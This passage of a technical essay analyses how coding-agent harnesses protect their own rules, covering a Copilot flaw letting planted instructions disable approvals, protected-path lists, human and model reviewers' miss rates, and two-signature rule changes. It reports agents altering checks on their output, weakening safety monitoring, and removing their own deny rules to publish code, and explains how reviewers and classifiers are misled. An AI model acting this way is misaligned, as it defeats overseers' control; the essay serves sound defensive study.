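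A simpler check is to repeat the original build and see whether the same file comes out. Wheeler recommends doing this first, but found that it often fails because organizations don't record everything that went into the build. A build is *reproducible* if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. Repeating the build would then expose someone who altered the matcher's executable on a download server, but it wouldn't expose Thompson's compiler, because everyone who used that compiler would get the same altered file.

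| Check | What success shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reading the source | the reader found no fault in it | whether the executable matches the source |
| reproducible build | the executable came from this source and these tools | whether the tools are corrupt |
| diverse double-compiling | the compiler matches its source, if the assumptions hold | whether the source itself is malicious |

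Diverse double-compiling thus makes reading the source worthwhile again. But someone still has to read it, and much depends on who wrote it.

### When agents write the harness

Coding agents increasingly write the software that runs them. Roesner and Kohno (2026) note in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that Claude Code wrote a substantial part of its own later versions, with human review.

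An agent in this position can openly propose a change to the matcher's source code, which takes effect if the reviewer accepts it, so the agent doesn't need Thompson's trick. Diverse double-compiling wouldn't detect the change, because the executable would match the source. An honest mistake in the matcher can open the same gap.

Let *H*ₙ be version *n* of the harness, and let *I*(*H*ₙ) be the statement that an agent running under *H*ₙ can't change the rules or the way *H*ₙ applies them. To guarantee this for all versions, one would have to show two things:

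- *I*(*H*₀) holds.
- For every *n*, if *I*(*H*ₙ) holds, then *I*(*H*ₙ₊₁) holds.

Write protection on the installed harness helps to establish *I*(*H*ₙ) for one version at a time. It doesn't protect the step to *H*ₙ₊₁ if the agent writes that version's source. That step depends on whoever reviews and installs the new version, so one bad review in the series can break the guarantee.

Wheeler's test can't be adapted to agents by having a second, trusted agent write the same program and comparing the results. The test relies on a source language with a fixed meaning and a compiler whose output is always the same. Two agents with the same task description will write different programs, and both might be correct. A second agent can still review the first one's code, but its opinion isn't proof.

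Experiments with agents that rewrite themselves suggest that the step between versions deserves attention. In three research systems, Roesner and Kohno found that harmful habits acquired during self-improvement can pass to later versions and often survive further rounds of improvement on clean material. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that their Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code to do better on tests, once altered a check on its own output. Agents in commercial use have also interfered with oversight. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

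Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small is useful here. Most of a harness draws text on a screen, calls the model and manages files, and does not need to be in *L*. If the matcher and the code around it form a small separate program that rarely changes, people can write it themselves or check every line of a change, and leave the rest to the agent. This program has to run in a separate process from the rest of the harness, because a change to any code in the matcher's process can affect the verdict.

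### An assistant that could turn off its own approvals

The flaw that let a planted instruction turn off GitHub Copilot's approvals in 2025 was much simpler than Thompson's trick. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* explains that Copilot could change files in the project without approval, including its own settings file, which contained the setting that was supposed to limit its edits.

Once approvals were off, an attacker could get Copilot to run code on the user's machine. The vulnerability became public on August 12, 2025, with a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it, and the official record in MITRE's public catalog of vulnerabilities points to the company's advisory and patch.

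The record classifies the flaw as command injection, a category for programs that let outside text become part of a command. That describes how the attack begins. In the access matrix, the fault was that the agent had "write" permission for its own rules. This would have been a fault even without an attacker, because the agent could have changed the setting by mistake.

Developers can repair such a fault by protecting the file, or by ignoring the setting when it comes from a place the agent can write to. Claude Code takes the second approach for its most permissive mode, which skips permission prompts. Anthropic says that if a project's settings files select this mode, Claude Code ignores the selection and starts the session in the mode that asks the user about most actions. The protection is weaker for auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. If a project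 file selects auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that selection and the starting mode in the user's own settings, and uses the built-in default. For terminal sessions that default is now usually auto mode, so an agent that could edit the project's settings could still replace a user's stricter choice with auto mode. Project files can set the other starting modes directly, including one that approves file edits automatically.

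Even the boundary of the workspace depends on the enforcement software. In 2026, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-65675 CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* described a flaw, since fixed, in which specially prepared content could make the agent write files outside the folder the user had opened. It affected users who had turned on automatic approval of edits. Until the update, an administrator who assumed that *W* included only the opened folder would have been wrong.

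### Lists of protected names

Coding agents need to write almost anywhere in a project, so vendors protect a list of exceptions. Codex and Claude Code have very different lists and enforce them in different ways:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is on the list | .git, .agents and .codex in each writable folder | about a dozen folders and more than thirty files |
| What applies it | the operating system's sandbox | the harness |
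| What happens to a write | the operating system refuses it | the result depends on the permission mode |

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox for working in a project makes the three protected folders and everything inside them read-only. The protection of .git also covers projects where .git is a file that points to the real folder elsewhere. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to scripts that the agent writes and runs. If the user turns the sandbox off, nothing enforces these limits.

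How Claude Code handles a write to a protected path depends on the mode. According to Anthropic, the ordinary modes prompt the user, auto mode leaves the decision to the second model, the mode that runs only approved tools refuses the write, and the mode that skips prompts allows it. An allow rule can't approve such a write in advance. Auto mode is usually the default, so unless the user chooses another mode, a model decides whether the agent may change the files that control it. Anthropic offers restricted sessions in which that model can't approve these writes. In the modes that prompt the user, the user can allow edits to Claude Code's settings folder for the rest of the session with a single answer.

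The .git folder is on both lists, although it contains no rules about agents. Most developers use Git to record versions of their code, and Git keeps a project's history and settings in .git. The folder can also contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before it records a new version. Anthropic warns that running Git in an unfamiliar folder can execute that folder's hooks. An agent that could write to .git could therefore leave a script for the user's next Git command to run, with the user's permissions and outside the agent's sandbox. The history matters too, because reviewers usually check what an agent changed by comparing the files with an earlier version in .git.

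Protecting .git also stops an agent in Codex's default sandbox from recording a new version, because that means writing to .git. The agent has to leave the sandbox to do it, which normally requires approval.

Most other entries on Claude Code's list are there for a similar reason. They include shell start-up files, settings for package managers and build tools, and configuration for several Git hook managers. The shell start-up files can also affect the harness itself. Some switches that turn off safety prompts work only when set in the environment from which the user starts Claude Code, and those files help set up that environment.

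### What a list of names can miss

A list of names is meant to cover the part of *L* that lies inside the workspace. It will be incomplete whenever a program on the machine uses a file that the vendor didn't think of. In the example installation, the helper is an ordinary script with a name that only this project uses, so no vendor could have listed it. Vendors also can't protect tests and build scripts in general, because editing them is part of the agent's job.

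New features create names that Anthropic has to add to its list. An earlier version didn't include the folder for mods, which are add-ons that can sometimes override a deny rule. Claude Code saves the mods it writes for the user in this folder, so the agent writes part of the enforcement software, though at the user's request. Anthropic has since added the folder, along with the stored copy of an organization's managed settings and any settings file that the user names when starting the session.

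A file or directory may also be missing when the protection begins, which is the same difficulty as with Tripunitara and Li's recreated configuration file. OpenAI states that .agents and .codex are read-only when they exist as directories. An administrator can meet this condition by creating both directories before the agent starts.

A vendor's list mostly covers its own product, so two agents on one machine might be able to write each other's settings.

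The administrator can do better by starting from the programs instead of the names, and checking whose rights each program that reads workspace files runs with. If a test script runs inside the agent's sandbox, the agent gains nothing by rewriting it, because the script can only do what the agent could already do. But if the harness, the updater or the user's own shell runs the same script, whatever the agent wrote there runs with their rights. So the hook's helper belongs outside the workspace, and project code should run only inside the sandbox, even when the user is trying out what the agent has built.

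## Can a human reviewer be relied on when the agent supplies the evidence?

Human reviewers stop some of an agent's harmful requests, but not reliably enough for a guarantee. This matters in the example installation because the agent's summaries can lead the reviewer to loosen a rule.

The agent supplies other evidence too. It describes the commands it wants to run, reports whether the tests passed, and may have written the tests. It also affects how many requests the reviewer has to answer and in what order. The agent can mislead the reviewer without intending to, since an agent that misunderstands a command will also describe it wrongly.

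An approval request can also be accurate but incomplete. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks normal. The request breaks the user's rule only because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

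### Rules, feedback and observations

A similar problem exists in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act so as to get as much of a numerical reward as possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine how such an agent could interfere with the process that produces its reward. In slightly simplified notation, the reward is

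*r* = *R*(*O*(*s*, *φ*), *θ*)

where *s* is the state of the world and *O*(*s*, *φ*) is what the reward function observes of it. The symbol *φ* stands for whatever links the observation to the state, such as a camera, and *θ* for the reward function's settings, which users may correct over time.

In one of their examples, an agent in a small grid world should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and a user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on squares that change what earns reward. To collect the most reward, it makes both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then gathers both. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own field of view, and the reward function counts them.

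The same kinds of interference are possible in the example installation:

| What the agent influences | In reinforcement learning | In the example installation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the objective, *θ* | it rewrites the reward function | it rewrites rules.toml |
| the feedback that shapes *θ* | it avoids or distorts the user's corrections | it affects what the reviewer approves |
| the observation, through *φ* | it makes the camera show something false | it gives the reviewer a misleading summary or test report |

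The ban on editing prevents the agent only from rewriting rules.toml directly. The other two kinds of influence also tend to occur together in the installation, because the same person reads the summary and edits the rules. A false observation can therefore lead that person to change the rules.

The analogy has limits. Everitt and colleagues ask whether an agent gains from tampering, and their remedies remove that gain by changing what the agent optimizes. For example, an agent can judge its plans by its current reward function, so that making a future one more generous doesn't make a plan score better (though some agents of this kind would resist corrections). But a coding agent at work isn't usually collecting a reward for each approval, and removing the incentive wouldn't stop it from misleading a reviewer by mistake or because of a planted instruction. A reward function is also a program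 that anyone can query as often as they like, whereas a person may answer the fiftieth request differently from the first.

One of the remedies carries over better. The agent pursues the objective that the user *would have* given it if it had followed some fixed, safe course of action. This addresses the gap in noninterference, which missed the reviewer because deleting the agent's actions left the reviewer's edit in place. The new condition also asks how the reviewer's decision would have changed. Let *h*(*q*, *e*) be the reviewer's answer to request *q* given evidence *e*, and let *e*₀ be evidence that the agent couldn't shape. The agent's evidence made no difference if

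*h*(*q*, *e*) = *h*(*q*, *e*₀).

Nobody can check this afterward, because the same person can't decide again as if for the first time. But a harness can show the reviewer *e*₀ from the start. The reviewer may still make a mistake, but the agent's account won't have caused it.

### How carefully people review

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attentive reviewers could also produce these rates. If 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests they know are harmful.

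Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it was about to make the default. Neither point explains the drop during sessions.

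The fall is consistent with older research on security warnings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, summarizes findings that people don't always understand permission requests and that they pay less attention to warnings that repeat, an effect psychologists call habituation. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of their attention may have moved from the prompts to the work.

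Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse.

People who review agents' code may also become less strict over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on changes that agents had proposed to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, and the typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits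 these results best, though some of the increase could reflect justified trust.

If people lose attention with repetition, asking them less often should help. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. The sandbox let 9,280 run without approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user who approved actions manually.

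But fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who wrote standing rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among those who approved every action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the standing rules, participants had personally approved 133. With so few prompts, fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason.

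### Showing the reviewer better evidence

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the evidence in a prompt matters by assigning 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
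| the exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| the same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts better is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. The analysis was exploratory. Half the requests were harmful, so participants had more reason to be alert than a developer at work. Even with the best version, they approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

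Good evidence also takes time to read. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take more than six and a half hours.

The best version relied on a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and never reads the agent's account of them. It also tracks where data came from. If the agent writes a new file from several inputs, the file inherits the origins of all of them:

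*origins*(new file) ⊇ *origins*(input 1) ∪ … ∪ *origins*(input *k*)

This is deliberately overcautious, because the agent may not have copied anything sensitive, but it means that no origin gets lost. In the invoice example, the monitor would still connect the report with the individual rows. If the record is incomplete, the monitor reports "unknown" instead of marking the action as safe. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Letting it block actions reduced the share of harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent.

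The reviewer also needs a *trusted path*, a channel to the trusted part of the system that untrusted programs can't alter or imitate. On Windows, for example, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before signing in brings up the genuine sign-in screen, because ordinary programs can't intercept that key combination. When an agent's action needs approval, the harness should create the approval prompt from the tool call it is about to run, display it where the agent's output can't appear, and accept an answer only from the reviewer. The harness should also run any tests from a copy that the agent can't edit and show the reviewer the results directly.

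A prompt in Claude Code contains a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and, according to Anthropic's documentation, the exact command. The agent writes the description, so the reviewer should base the decision on the command.

Even exact text can look wrong on a screen. Unicode, the standard character set for computer text, includes invisible characters and characters that change the direction of writing, so two different commands may look the same. If *d*(*a*) is the display of action *a*, the harness should ensure that

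*d*(*a*) = *d*(*a*′) only if *a* = *a*′.

It can do this by putting a visible mark in place of every such character and never cutting off part of a long command.

An approval that covers future actions is harder to review, because the reviewer has to judge actions the agent hasn't requested yet. Claude Code offers a lasting approval only if the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve the action just once. This rule is sensible, but it covers only the text of commands, not everything they may do.

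This gap between text and effect has led to accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, typically showing a command but not its effect on the user's files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

### What automatic reviewers read

The reviewer is now often a language model. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, has been the default for terminal sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is Auto-review. Mistral's coding agent has one called Smart approve, and the company's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* warns that it is "a classifier, not a sandbox".

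| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Mistral Smart approve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What it reviews** | most actions except reading files and editing them inside the project | actions that ask to leave the sandbox | calls that need approval and that no rule or earlier approval covers |
| **What it considers** | the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact | the user's request and the details of the tool call |
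| **After repeated refusals** | a person decides, or the run ends if nobody is there | the agent has to stop | the user decides |

To limit the agent's influence on the classifier in auto mode, Anthropic has the harness remove the agent's messages, its descriptions of commands and its tool results before the classifier reads the record. The agent therefore can't argue for its request, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Including the agent's messages and tool results also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. But without the tool results, the classifier may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made it up.

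This is a partial version of the evidence *e*₀, because the agent still writes the tool calls. When it delegates a task to a sub-agent, it also writes the instruction that takes the place of the user's message, so everything in the task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the agent delegates the task, while the user's real request is still available, and again when the results come back.

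Auto mode's default instructions tell the classifier to block the agent from changing its own permission settings, which is useful for a constraint file.

In OpenAI's Auto-review, an action doesn't run if its review fails or takes too long. The reviewer always denies requests it rates as critical risk, and it approves high-risk ones only if the user has authorized them clearly enough.

### What tests of automatic reviewers found

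Auto mode did much better than the 1,053 testers, blocking 937 (89%) of the same dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they blocked. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands to just 943. Auto mode's success rate stayed the same over long sessions.

But these commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also unnecessarily blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

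Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also found gaps in auto mode when it ran tests with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a set it hadn't.

OpenAI's results are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far and 99.3% of prompt injections of three kinds. It approved about 99% of real requests from OpenAI staff, which is more than people approve. This again shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of review. Testers who tried to mislead Auto-review sometimes succeeded. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees, and they point out that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless,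 or do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

Comparisons between products need care. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission prompts turned off, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, which also includes a sandbox. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

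### Judging a command by what it does

Automatic reviewers have particular trouble with harm that isn't visible in the request. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for rebuilding a project. In one workspace the command deletes only temporary files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history, because that project's build file contains instructions to delete them. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which will happen. In the example installation, the agent can edit such build files.

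Wu and colleagues therefore built Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment before deciding whether to allow it. Caper records which files the command changed, whether it read passwords, and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

In a test of 102 tasks with harm hidden in a project's tools, 62.7% ended in harm when Claude Code's auto mode was the reviewer, compared with 6.9% when Caper took its place. Both setups used the same agent model and the same reviewing model, neither of them Anthropic's, so the first figure doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

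Each dangerous task had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command. Caper's reviewer refused 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report on effects, but only 1.0% with it. The report thus let the reviewer be strict about dangerous commands without refusing many harmless ones.

A trial run has limits. Caper has to disconnect the network during the run, because a rollback can't retrieve data that a program has already sent. A program may behave differently the next time it runs. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to Caper. The report can still contain text that the agent influenced, and a model has to interpret the report.

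### People or models?

The case for automatic review is strong where the alternative is a person clicking through hundreds of prompts. A model doesn't tire, and it can check every request the harness sends it. It can also work without the agent's explanations, although a human reviewer could do the same if the screen left them out. But the model still reads tool calls that the agent wrote, can misjudge what the user agreed to, and may share blind spots with the agent if both use similar models.

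Neither kind of reviewer is reliable enough to support a guarantee. If a reviewer catches 89% of dangerous requests and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all of ten such requests is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. If the mistakes aren't independent, the agent may be able to get the same kind of request through every time.

Despite the 13.6% result, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems in use. Someone who sets aside time for one important change can consider it more carefully than someone answering a fifty-first prompt. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do push back when they have a whole proposal to consider, although plans may also be wrong more often. Requests to loosen rules.toml should be rare enough to get that kind of attention,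 and the evidence for them should come from the harness's own records.

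## Who writes the rules, and can they be changed without giving the agent a say?

Somebody usually has to be able to edit a constraint file, because projects get new folders, teams adopt new tools, and some rules turn out to be wrong, as Bell Main's did. When somebody changes rules.toml, the working test requires that the agent have no influence on the result. But coding agents already influence their rules through the ordinary procedures for changing them.

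### How agents shape their own rules

An agent most often influences its rules through saved approvals, such as the permanent allow rule that Claude Code writes when a user answers "don't ask again". The agent chooses which commands to request and how to word them, so it affects which rules the user considers. According to Anthropic, one answer to a compound command can save up to five rules.

OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex may propose a rule itself when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and advises users to review the suggestion carefully. The rule contains a prefix, the opening words of a command, and covers every command that begins with them. A prefix that is one word too short can cover far more than the command the user saw. For example, "git log" covers the command for viewing a project's history, while "git" alone also covers the commands that publish or delete work.

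Each approval saved after an agent's request creates a rule, and any call that rule covers then runs without an approval prompt. The set of calls that run this way grows with the agent's requests until someone removes rules by hand.

Some users have the agent write its own restrictions. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, Bosch (2026) describes telling Claude Code to block web access and the publishing of changes. The agent did this by editing its own settings. When Bosch later wanted to publish fixes to two open-source projects, the deny rules blocked this without showing a prompt. Bosch asked how to change the settings, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now". The agent removed two deny rules, ran the commands to publish both fixes, and offered to restore the rules.

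Bosch argues that the agent should have asked what this ambiguous message meant. This is one user's account, and the message can fairly be read as permission. Even so, the agent that was trying to publish the changes also edited the rule against publishing them, and nobody else reviewed the edit first. Claude Code's protected paths now send most such edits to the user or a reviewing model for approval.

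A repository can also contain its own agent settings, so anyone who can write to the repository can propose rules for the agents that work there. Vendors respond with trusted-folder checks. Claude Code's dialog lists the allow rules that the project would activate, and Codex loads a project's rules only if the user trusts the project's settings. Mistral's agent lists the files it found, but the company warns that the dialog doesn't analyze them.

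These checks attach trust to a folder, but the rules inside it can change. Mistral tells users to review a project's configuration again whenever it changes. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves, uses a stricter method that ties a person's approval to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes the person read. Any edit changes the fingerprint and cancels the approval.

### The case for keeping models out

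Mellafe Zuvic, whose audit found that common agent frameworks don't check the values in tool calls by default, requires that no part of a policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. Under this rule, a model can't draft the policy offline or update it during a session, and the policy must stay fixed for the whole conversation.

The argument for having an operator write the rules is that letting the model set its own limits would be circular. If a model proposes a payment and also determines which accounts it may pay, one planted instruction can corrupt both the payment and the list of allowed accounts. When an operator writes the list instead, the instruction can still change the proposed payment but not the list.

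This argument is convincing for rules written during a task. It is weaker for rules drafted offline, because a model that drafts them before reading any untrusted text hasn't encountered the planted instruction. However, if someone tampered with the model itself, a threat the audit includes, the model could leave a gap in an offline draft too.

The word "indirectly" also makes the demand hard to meet. An administrator who fixes a rule after reading an agent's error report is using model output. Bell Main, whose second agent found that the deny rule didn't cover scripts, used it too. Taken literally, the demand would forbid repairs like these.

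### The case for model-written drafts

A general-purpose agent needs different permissions for each task, and people are unlikely to write a new policy every time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a model write the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. Ordinary code then refuses any tool call that no rule in the policy allows.

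In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for this, and the system asks for approval because the change would allow new calls. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so the system accepts it automatically.

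Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| none | 39.9% |
| the initial policy, with no updates | 2.5% |
| updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with automatic approval, and handwritten rules reduced it to zero.

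Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the initial policy, which the model wrote from trusted text. This is good evidence for drafting the policy before a task. The system approved every expansion in that test, so the 1.0% figure isn't evidence for requiring approval for expansions. Attack rates also cover only the attacks that someone tried. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends examining the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behavior.

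*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions, so a misled model may relax the policy. Requiring approval to expand permissions answers this objection if the approver reviews each expansion properly, but not if approval is automatic.

A drafted policy can also be wrong without any attack. In tests for *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote policies in a single step made errors in 62.5% of those meant to deny access. It also left out the necessary condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. One typical error turns a rule for "the assigned nurse" into a rule for every nurse, which a syntax check accepts because the code is valid.

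*Reparo* (2026) reports that 99–100% of its model-written policies were valid after automatic repair, meaning only that the policy language's own checker accepted them. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) found in *RAISE* that even leading models often write policies that don't match the stated requirements. They train models with feedback from a formal verifier, but the verifier needs a correct policy for comparison, which an administrator with a new requirement usually doesn't have.

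*ActGov* (2026) gives both a model and administrators a role in setting the rules. The model proposes rules, the logical constraint solver Z3 searches them for gaps and conflicts, and administrators confirm the final version.

Requiring people to write the rules without a model seems too strict for permissions that change with each task, because people would probably write one broad policy for everything instead. The requirement is reasonable for the few rules that protect rules.toml, the enforcement software and the logs, because those rules seldom change.

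### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

Long before AI agents existed, businesses had to let people change important records without letting them commit fraud. Clark and Wilson (1987) turned the usual safeguards into a model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military security was mostly about keeping information secret, whereas businesses cared more about keeping it correct.

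The model has two main ideas. One is the *well-formed transaction*, where users can change important data only through procedures that keep it valid. The other is *separation of duty*, which divides a task among several people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. For example, the person who orders goods shouldn't also confirm their arrival and authorize the payment.

| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the example installation |
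| --- | --- | --- |
| constrained data item | data that must stay correct | rules.toml |
| unconstrained data item | input that could contain anything | a draft from a user or the agent |
| transformation procedure | a certified program that may change constrained data | the program that installs new rules |
| integrity verification procedure | a program that confirms the data is valid | a check that the file parses and contains the required rules |

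The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and blocks all other changes to constrained data. Every procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. Only people authorized to certify a procedure may change the list of who can run it, and they may not run it themselves.

A procedure may accept unconstrained data if it is certified, for every possible input, either to turn the input into valid data or to reject it. This is a direct alternative to Mellafe Zuvic's demand, since a model may draft a rule as long as the procedure that installs it is safe whatever the draft contains.

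A program can check that a draft parses, but it can't determine whether a new permission is wise. Some changes therefore need human approval, and separation of duty determines who can give it.

L3M applies this principle to agents. A party that can write something that has an effect may not also authorize it. An agent can grant rights to agents it starts but never to itself. A computer-checked proof covers the ban on self-granting.

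### A rule change with two signatures

In the example installation, anyone, including the agent, can draft a change to rules.toml. A program outside the agent's reach compares the draft with the current rules and shows the approvers which additional calls the draft would allow. Each approver then signs the change with a private key.

Let *F* be the current file, *n* its version number, *F*′ the new file and *h* the hash function. The installer accepts *F*′ only if two different approvers, neither of whom wrote it, have signed

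(*n* + 1, *h*(*F*), *h*(*F*′)).

The first hash ties the signatures to the version being replaced, and the second ties them to the exact text of the new rules. The version number keeps anyone from reinstalling an old, more permissive file that still has genuine signatures. This closes the gap with the backup tool if that tool also has to go through the installer.

The installer must be the only program that can write rules.toml, and the agent must not be able to use the approvers' keys. If the agent runs under an approver's account while the signing key is unlocked, it may be able to produce a signature itself.

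The approvers must also be independent. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent parties before stored information gains authority. It defines parties as independent if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains. Without that separation, one attacker could pose as both.

In Hossain and colleagues' test, people using the best approval screen approved about a quarter of harmful requests. If two approvers each missed a quarter independently, both would miss about 6%. But if both rely on the same misleading summary, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. At least one of them should work only from the computed comparison and the harness's records.

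### An administrator's layer

Requiring two signatures for every small change would be slow, so organizations often set the most important rules centrally and leave the rest to users. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a central layer of settings for Claude Code that users and projects can't override, although some stricter values they set still apply.

This doesn't stop lower layers from adding permissions. Leaving aside prompts and permission modes, the calls that the rules allow are

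(*allow*₁ ∪ … ∪ *allow*ₖ) ∖ (*deny*₁ ∪ … ∪ *deny*ₖ)

where each number stands for one layer. A user can allow anything that no layer denies. An administrator can prevent this by making the managed layer the only source of permission rules. But Claude Code then also ignores the deny rules in user and project files, so Anthropic advises administrators to copy the ones they rely on into the managed layer.

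One part of Codex's layer can only add restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, an administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require a prompt for it, but can't allow it. These rules combine with the user's, and the strictest decision applies.

Such a layer works only if the harness loads it. If Codex can't fetch an organization's requirements from OpenAI's service and has no valid stored copy, it continues without them. Claude Code refuses to start if a managed file isn't valid JSON. But if it doesn't have permission to read the file, and no other administrator source supplies a policy, it starts without the file's policy. An administrator who tries to protect the file by making it readable only by root could therefore disable the policy.

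Anthropic also warns that a developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the managed source. Organizations can reinstall the file on a schedule, which limits how long such an edit lasts.

Progent has a similar layer of fixed, handwritten rules, which guarantees that a task policy can't undo an explicit prohibition. Shi and colleagues overstate this guarantee when they claim that adding a task policy can't allow any call that the fixed policy doesn't already allow. In their algorithm, the task policy decides every call that the fixed policy doesn't mention, so it can allow calls that the fixed policy doesn't.

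### Changes that only narrow

It would save work if the installer could accept harmless changes without signatures. The usual proposal, which Progent follows, is to accept any change that removes permissions and adds none. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ passes when

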